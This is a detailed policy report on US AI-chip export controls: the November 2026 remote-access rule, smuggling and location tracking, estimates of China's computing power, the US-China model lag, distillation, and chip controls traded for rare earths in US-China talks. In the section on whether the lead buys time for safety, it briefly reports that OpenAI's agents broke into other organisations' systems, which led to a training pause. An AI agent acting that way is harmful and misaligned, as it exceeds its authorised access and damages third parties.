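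The January 2026 rule deliberately loosened the limits, though it also took memory into account. Only chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second qualify for case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200, is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900, with a memory speed of about 6,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, is far over both limits, at 36,000 and 8,000. Because a chip must already have been on sale in the United States, a company cannot design a new one to fit under these limits, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20 under earlier rules. But the H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, and more than three times the level at which BIS had presumed denial since 2023.

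### Diversion and location tracking

Diverting chips to China requires a buyer whom BIS has no reason to refuse. For example, a company in Southeast Asia orders servers and names a local data centre in the paperwork, and someone later ships the servers to China. Singapore has investigated one such case, in which servers went from Singapore to Malaysia and may then have been sent elsewhere, contrary to the declaration, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The company was Megaspeed, whose case is part of the political fight over chip sales. Smuggled chips take up little space. A typical server holds eight, so 1,000 H200s fit into 125 servers, which a few lorries can carry.

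Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the machines, but they only learn what was there on that day. Location tracking would let the chip help to prove where it is, and one of the bills before Congress would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. The usual design relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
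3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. That range includes southern Malaysia but not Shenzhen, which is some 2,600 kilometres away and from which a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but they cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer.

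A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it has moved, because busy networks also cause delays. A reply after 30 milliseconds fails to confirm that a chip is still in Malaysia, but does not show that it has left. A chip that sends no reply might be in China, in a warehouse, or broken. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another device near the server, and it is little help with older chips that lack a suitable key. Even a perfect version would give only the chip's location, so it would not detect a Chinese company using every chip in a Malaysian data centre over the internet.

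### Remote access

A customer that rents chips can log in from anywhere, upload its code and data, train a model and download the weights as a file. A Chinese developer can therefore get most of the benefit of owning H100s, or even Blackwells, without importing any chips.

In May 2025 BIS began to qualify its old advice that renting out computing power was not an export. In guidance summarised by Mondaq, it warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", a sign that the chips might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. It added that a foreign company could be put on the Entity List for doing such training. A red flag obliges an exporter to ask questions, but it is not a general ban, and Chinese companies kept renting computing power. By the time BIS acted in November 2026, data centres used by these companies had received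 billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register. Morrison Foerster dates publication to 19 November, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) also lists the rule in that day's issue. ETV Bharat mistakenly reported that the rule applied as soon as BIS issued it, but filing a rule only lets the public read it before publication. The deadlines that matter to companies run from the publication date. Shipments already on their way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

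Under the central provision, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China or the other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of roughly 750. The limit seems to apply to all such customers together, so ten Chinese companies with 80 H100s each would exceed it.

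WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold is low for a cloud business, but it still allows substantial AI development. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which would take about five months on 758 chips.

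BIS counts "linked data centres" as one, so a customer cannot get around the limit by spreading its work across sites that share workloads. Sites that do not share workloads apparently each get their own limit of 12 million. Splitting work this way would be awkward for training one large model, but much less so for serving many users, because different sites can serve different users.

Exporters must also find out who the data centre's customers are and obtain records of its checks on them, including whether anyone from an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use.

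On Holland & Knight's reading, the duty also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. A French start-up that rents chips in Malaysia and sells its model to a retailer in Shanghai could therefore count towards the limit, and the company renting out the chips may have no way of knowing about the sale.

Data centre operators are also liable, even if they had no part in importing the chips. If an operator gives Chinese customers access above the limit after the chips have arrived, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already above the limit on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt from this part of the rule.

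A data centre may serve Chinese companies without a licence if they use the chips only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users, and if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption excludes systems that generate new content, but online retailers and social media companies will probably find it useful. The same chips can run both kinds of system, and an outsider cannot tell from the hardware which kind a customer is running, so BIS will have to trust the exporters' reports.

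To limit diversion, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for any buyer and any use. About 45 countries are now subject to such a requirement. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls. However, buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, product, quantity, TPP and destination. Microsoft could therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one if it then rented enough of them to Chinese companies.

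The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but with a presumption of approval, and BIS has approved some organisations to receive chips without one. The rule is stricter for chip factories. If a chip's designer is from an embargoed country, one of the five new countries or certain others, the factory loses some of the ways it could show that the chip was not a controlled data-centre chip. This also affects designers from some friendly countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for companies headquartered in Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

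The formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule removes the country tiers, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's worldwide extension of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and the new controls partly depend on it. Because the control on weights is gone, a Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips below the threshold can take the weights to China without breaking that part of the law.

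BIS also said that an older rule had always required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It said that companies that had broken this rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. They are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice on rented computing power.

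As of early December 2026, BIS had not said what it would look for in a data centre's application, or what would happen to an operator that applied in time but had no answer after 90 days. If BIS approves most applications, the rule's main effect will be to record which Chinese companies rent American chips, and where.

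## What the chip controls have achieved

Supporters say the chip controls slow Chinese AI, preserve the American lead and allow more time to make AI safe. One claim can be true without the others. China might keep up despite a shortage of chips by using them well, and the United States might stay ahead without using any of its lead to make AI safe.

### China's computing power

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it undervalues the H20 and probably overvalues Huawei's chips.

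In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst for the newsletter, which covers Chinese technology and policy, added up every source of supply as of early 2026:

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
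| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. A colleague independently got nearly the same total by estimating the chips needed to train and serve China's models. But the largest item is also the least certain, because the analyst had to guess the number of unreported rental deals. If the estimate is roughly right, the controls left China's biggest source of computing power mostly open until the remote access rule of November 2026.

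The research institute Epoch AI used customs records instead. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by owner, puts Chinese companies' share lower, at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but that figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China.

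The gap also appears between individual data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because successful smugglers leave few records. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cited reports of tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number from both ends of the trade.

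Epoch estimated smuggling from the export end by first adding up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Megaspeed's missing chips and a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro make up almost nine-tenths of that total. Epoch then lowered the figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

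At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells and got 700,000 chips. Its combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. 660,000 chips would provide about a third of the computing power inside China.

Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch. The controls therefore fail to stop many chips, but they still raise the price. Smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so Chinese buyers get fewer for their money.

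### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The Ascends are also much weaker than Nvidia's chips, so the 1.5 million amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The newest version, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

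Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Epoch estimates that 430,000 of the 2026 chips will use up Huawei's remaining foreign memory, 750,000 will use a slower kind, and only about 240,000 will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

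US policy limits Huawei's processors fairly directly. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent.

Chinese companies describe the situation more favourably. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a 2025 claim by a Huawei executive that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American limits. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If Meituan's claim is true, China can train large models on its own hardware, though 50,000 chips is a large share of its small domestic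 supply.

### What China would have had without the controls

China is clearly short of chips, but that doesn't prove that the US controls slowed it down much, because nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought or made without the controls.

H20 sales allow a rough guess at how much computing power the controls denied Chinese buyers. By Epoch's figures, those buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025 and got the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s. Several of Epoch's smuggling cases imply that the manufacturer charged about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s, with more than three times the arithmetic capacity. The real loss may have been smaller, because H100s were scarce everywhere and the H20's fast memory suits it to running models for users. It may also have been larger,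 because companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips.

A lack of money could also explain the shortage. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which The Next Web (2026) summarises. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. American firms would probably have bought far more chips than Chinese firms even without the controls. But investors may also avoid Chinese developers because chips are hard to get, so the controls may have caused part of the funding gap.

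Chinese developers often say that a lack of advanced chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to having used less computing power in training. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, other Chinese technology leaders also played down the chances of overtaking the United States. The admission in the technical report is harder to dismiss than complaints about the controls, because developers who want the controls lifted have a reason to complain.

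Many commentators took DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that the controls had failed, because its V3 model used chip time worth only about $5.6 million at rental prices. Allen, a policy researcher who testified to a House committee in 2025, saw some merit in the view that the controls had not restrained China, but rejected the idea that good AI no longer needs huge numbers of chips. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. DeepSeek also used H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023, so V3 is weak evidence about the stricter limits that followed.

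### Whether the controls help Huawei

Critics argue that the controls will backfire in the long run. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives it revenue to improve its chips and customers to find the faults in its software. Jensen Huang repeated this argument under questioning in Congress on 1 December 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. (At the same session he conceded that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.)

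Chinese chips come with unreliable and badly documented programming tools, and Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If they could buy Western chips freely, these developers would have less reason to help Huawei fix its tools.

Sales of Chinese chips have grown, as the critics predicted. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei's AI chip sales were on course to rise by at least 60 per cent in 2026, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

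But China has bought few H200s since Washington allowed the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earns some from weaker chips. Part of the reason is that Chinese companies waited several months for Beijing's permission to order the H200, and even then only certain institutions could buy it, for certain uses.

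This supports the reply from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls. It expects Beijing to create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States sells, so American sales would do little to hold Huawei back. The critics can answer that Beijing turned to Huawei because years of changing US rules had made Nvidia an unreliable supplier. If so, the United States allowed H200 sales too late to test their argument.

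Supporters also reply that Huawei can't make enough chips to take advantage of a protected market. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, that output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate for 2026, from which Huawei would need only about a thirteenfold increase to reach half of Nvidia's output that year.

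The objection is weaker against the controls on chipmaking equipment, because extra customers do little for a company whose factories lack the tools to supply them. It is strongest for the 2030s, because Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its Ascend chips from 2030 to make up for its older factories, and sales made now will help pay for that work.

### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The comparison starts after the first chip controls of October 2022, so it cannot show whether the controls widened the gap.

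CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, found a similar lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It estimated that V4 Pro's ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

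DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of only two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On one set of published mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 100. On an unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

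CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, and part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI, so it is not neutral. However, it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch's separate estimate is close to CAISI's.

Stanford's AI Index appears to contradict both, with a gap of just 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, but it measures the gap in test scores rather than time. When the best models are all near the top of a test, a few points can represent many months of progress.

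### Open-weight models and China

Several other measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with.

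Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only skill at cyberattacks, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for October.

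| Comparison | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models behind American ones, general ability | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
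| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in the open-weight figures can differ from China's lag, though people often treat the two as the same because most of the best open models of 2026 are Chinese. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, while OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of theirs. The open-weight lag would vanish if an American company released its best model openly, and it would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, but neither change would affect how close China is to the frontier.

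The averages also cover different periods, and Epoch's four-month figure depends on a generous test for catching up. So the lower number doesn't mean that China has halved the gap.

### Copying a stronger model

A lag of seven or eight months is surprisingly short for a country with a fraction of the computing power. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, though Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing power to train, a ratio based on a speculative figure for GPT-5. Better methods explain some of the short lag, and distillation probably explains some of the rest.

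Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. This needs far less computing power than discovering good answers by trial and error, as the stronger model's developer did. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic supports strict chip controls, and the accusation helps its case for them.

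Chip controls do nothing to stop distillation, since a Chinese company needs only an account with an American one. But distillation requires someone else to build the better model first, so it is more useful for following than for overtaking. It may also copy some skills better than others. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind American models at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if American models refuse many questions about attacks, which leaves less to copy.

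The gap may matter less in everyday work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

### Whether the lead has bought time for safety

Chip controls slow Chinese developers but not American ones, so on their own they do not delay the first dangerous system if an American company is going to build it. The controls only let American developers slow down while losing less of their lead.

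A lead can also help even if nobody slows down. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks when testers asked it to, so delaying such models by a few months is useful. Chip controls contribute to this delay if they hold back the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open models. But a lag of four to seven months is not long to repair the computer systems of hospitals and power companies, and its length doesn't show how many of them have used the time.

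The larger claim holds only if someone gives up part of the lead in exchange for safety. As of early December 2026, no federal law required developers to do so. Bessent has argued for keeping the lead, calling it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His argument supports staying ahead but gives developers no reason to use a month of the lead for testing.

OpenAI paused some of its training for a few weeks in 2026, after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. A pause that short would use up only a small part of a seven-month lead. The pause would count in favour of the controls if the lead made OpenAI more willing to stop, but the break-ins are enough to explain the decision.

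## Chips as a bargaining item in US–China trade talks

Chip controls can protect an American lead only while the government keeps and enforces them. Since 2025, the United States has several times eased them or put off new ones while negotiating with China over tariffs, soybeans and metals. Officials justify the controls on national security grounds, so it matters whether they eased them because the danger had passed or in exchange for trade concessions.

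### How a control becomes something to trade

A security control usually turns into a bargaining item in four steps:

1. One government restricts a product. Buyers in the other country pay more or make do with something worse, so their government now wants relief.
2. That government restricts something the first country needs.
3. Companies on both sides complain, and negotiators agree to suspend the two restrictions together, normally until a fixed date.
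4. As the date approaches, they bargain over an extension.

China can respond to a US chip restriction within a day. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, and on 3 December China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Makers of chips, satellites and weapons need all three metals.

A government that knows this pattern has a reason to add controls it doesn't need, because it loses little by giving them up later. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell a real security measure from one meant for bargaining. The best clue is whether the risk or the other side's offer changed before the government lifted the control.

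### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

On 9 April 2025, a week after Trump announced the highest US tariffs in nearly a century, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The government gave the risk that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers as its reason. Nvidia told investors that it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

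Meanwhile, US tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods to 125 per cent, before talks in Geneva in May cut them to 30 and 10 per cent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) presented the deal as a path to opening China's market. In late May Washington began to require licences for chip-design software sold to China. It dropped the requirement about five weeks later, in early July, after China agreed in London to speed up shipments of rare earths. The quick reversal suggests that the control had more to do with bargaining than with a security danger.

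The H20 also became part of the bargaining. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised it licences to sell the chip in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the next day that the sales were part of the deal on rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. Lutnick also pointed out that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, an early version of the argument that selling older chips does no harm.

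In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. According to the officials, the US had already allowed H20 sales in exchange for magnets from China, so Nvidia was now paying for permission that had been part of that trade.

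Washington's 15 per cent share of H20 sales amounted to almost nothing. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the three months to October 2025, and 15 per cent of that is $7.5 million. Chinese regulators had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, which limited what Washington could get for allowing the sales. According to PC Gamer's *Trump says that nobody 'other than the United States' should have Nvidia's*, in September Beijing also stopped some of China's largest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip designed for China, which Nvidia had valued as a $2 billion to $5 billion opportunity.

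### Why rare earths give Beijing leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals that occur in many countries but rarely in rich deposits. They are so chemically similar that a refinery may need hundreds of stages to separate them. Refining also produces toxic waste, so most countries left it to China. Neodymium makes very strong magnets, and a little dysprosium keeps them working at high temperatures. Manufacturers put these magnets in car motors, missiles and hard drives.

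China does 91 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining and makes 94 per cent of its rare-earth magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). The site is not an authority on mining, but the International Energy Agency has published the same shares. The US imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, far less than the $2.5 billion of H20 chips that Nvidia could not ship in a single quarter. Stopping the trade therefore costs Chinese sellers little, while an American carmaker that lacks a few magnets can't finish a car. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets.

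If the two governments swap chips for magnets, China also gets something lasting in return for something it can withdraw. A data centre can use a chip for years, and Washington can't take it back. But a factory uses up its magnets and has to order more, so Beijing can halt sales whenever it likes.

China's leverage will weaken as other countries build refineries. Trump said in Manila in November 2026 that the United States would catch up within ten months, which looks very optimistic given China's share of refining.

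### The truce of autumn 2025

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for certain rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs. The larger clash came in the autumn. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which covered subsidiaries of firms on its restricted lists. On 9 October China widened its own controls, including by claiming authority over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. This claim closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

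The two presidents settled in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and Braumiller Law Group's *Trade Alert President Trump Signed An Executive Order* (2025) give the main terms, most of which ran for a year from 10 November 2025:

| Subject | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tariffs | Halves the tariff linked to fentanyl, from 20 to 10 per cent; keeps the "reciprocal" tariff at 10 per cent | Suspends its retaliatory tariffs |
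| Export controls | Suspends the Affiliates Rule | Suspends the controls of 9 October; issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
| Shipping | Suspends fees on Chinese ships | Removes its countermeasures |
| Purchases | None | Buys 12 million tonnes of US soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year from 2026 to 2028 |
| Companies | Extends some tariff exemptions | Ends investigations of US chip companies |

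The American summary overstated China's concessions. China kept an additional 10 per cent tariff on American goods, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026). The White House also said the general licences effectively removed every mineral control imposed since 2023, but American officials were still complaining of shortages a year later.

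The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of a security control used as a bargaining item. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes its suspension as a direct exchange for relief on rare earths. The subsidiaries the rule covers were no less of a risk in November 2025 than in September. When BIS extended the suspension in November 2026, it gave no substantive reason and did not consider the public comments it had received, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule can return without further notice, so it remains useful as a threat.

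### The H200 and the ban on export taxes

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent. He named no Chinese concession in return. Because Nvidia would make the payment, the arrangement resembled a sale of export permission to an American company more than a trade with China.

The earlier 15 per cent share had already drawn a serious legal objection. Article I of the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has enforced this strictly, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge was based on the value of the cargo, which had little to do with the cost of the harbour services. A share of chip revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act of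 2018 also forbids fees for processing or considering a licence application.

The best defence of the arrangement was that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, so the payment was a contract and not a tax. That argument is weak if a company can get a licence only by agreeing. But the companies with the clearest right to sue also needed the licences, so they had little reason to annoy the officials who grant them. In late August 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not put the arrangement into a regulation.

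For the H200, the administration moved the charge from the exit to the entrance. Under Trump's proclamation of 14 January 2026 it works like this:

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they travel to the United States, where a laboratory tests them, as the licensing policy requires.
2. The importer pays a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive.
3. The chips go on to China under a BIS licence.

The Constitution allows taxes on imports. The tariff covers only a narrow range of chips, including the H200, and exempts chips that stay in American data centres, so in practice it falls mainly on chips bound for export. Importers can normally reclaim most of a tariff when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules that out. A challenger could reasonably argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax.

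The chip tariff survived the Supreme Court's ruling on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise tariffs (West 2026, *Trump Tariff Tracker*), because it rests on a different law. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds.

So far the dispute involves very little money. Chinese companies have bought few H200s and turned instead to domestic suppliers and rented computing power abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*. The 25 per cent charge on H200s also does nothing for security, since it doesn't make the chips any less useful to Chinese laboratories.

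### The three summits of 2026

The February ruling weakened Washington's position before the year's first summit. It struck down the legal basis for both American tariffs that the truce had left in place, so China got relief from them without giving anything in return. Replacement tariffs generally need long investigations, but BIS can restrict a chip by letter, which makes export controls one of the fastest threats the administration has left.

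Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists these results:

- China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft as a first order.
- It would buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year until 2028, with a proportionate amount for the rest of 2026, on top of the soybeans.
- It would "address" American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium.
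- The two governments would set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment.

China's Commerce Ministry also announced mutual tariff cuts, but the White House document did not mention tariffs (Fortune, 2026). The Board of Trade was limited to non-sensitive goods, which at least formally excluded advanced chips. Trump still treated other security matters as negotiable. After the summit he called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip". Secretary of State Marco Rubio later told lawmakers that the sales were not up for negotiation, but the package was still unresolved in November.

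In Washington in September, the two sides agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. American farm products, wood and medical devices would benefit, as would Chinese toys and small appliances. Neither government gave the new rates or a starting date, according to The Free Press Journal's *Trump-Xi Talks*. The White House added that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, but the coal does not appear in China's list of results. The package was still not final on 9 November, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspensions of 24% tariff on US goods* (2026) reports. (The AI dialogue agreed at the same summit was a separate matter.)

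The two countries extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Washington had first considered three to six months and Beijing wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026). American officials complained that China was behind on its farm purchases and slow with rare earths. Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's Foreign Ministry, was unworried by the short extension, saying that the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would come back to ask for magnets.

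Chips were largely absent from the September talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the US had taken export controls that were national security issues "off the table", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks Beijing has become more confident that China can make its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers to have only 21 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026. If Chan is right, Washington can now get less in return for relaxing its controls than it could have in 2025.

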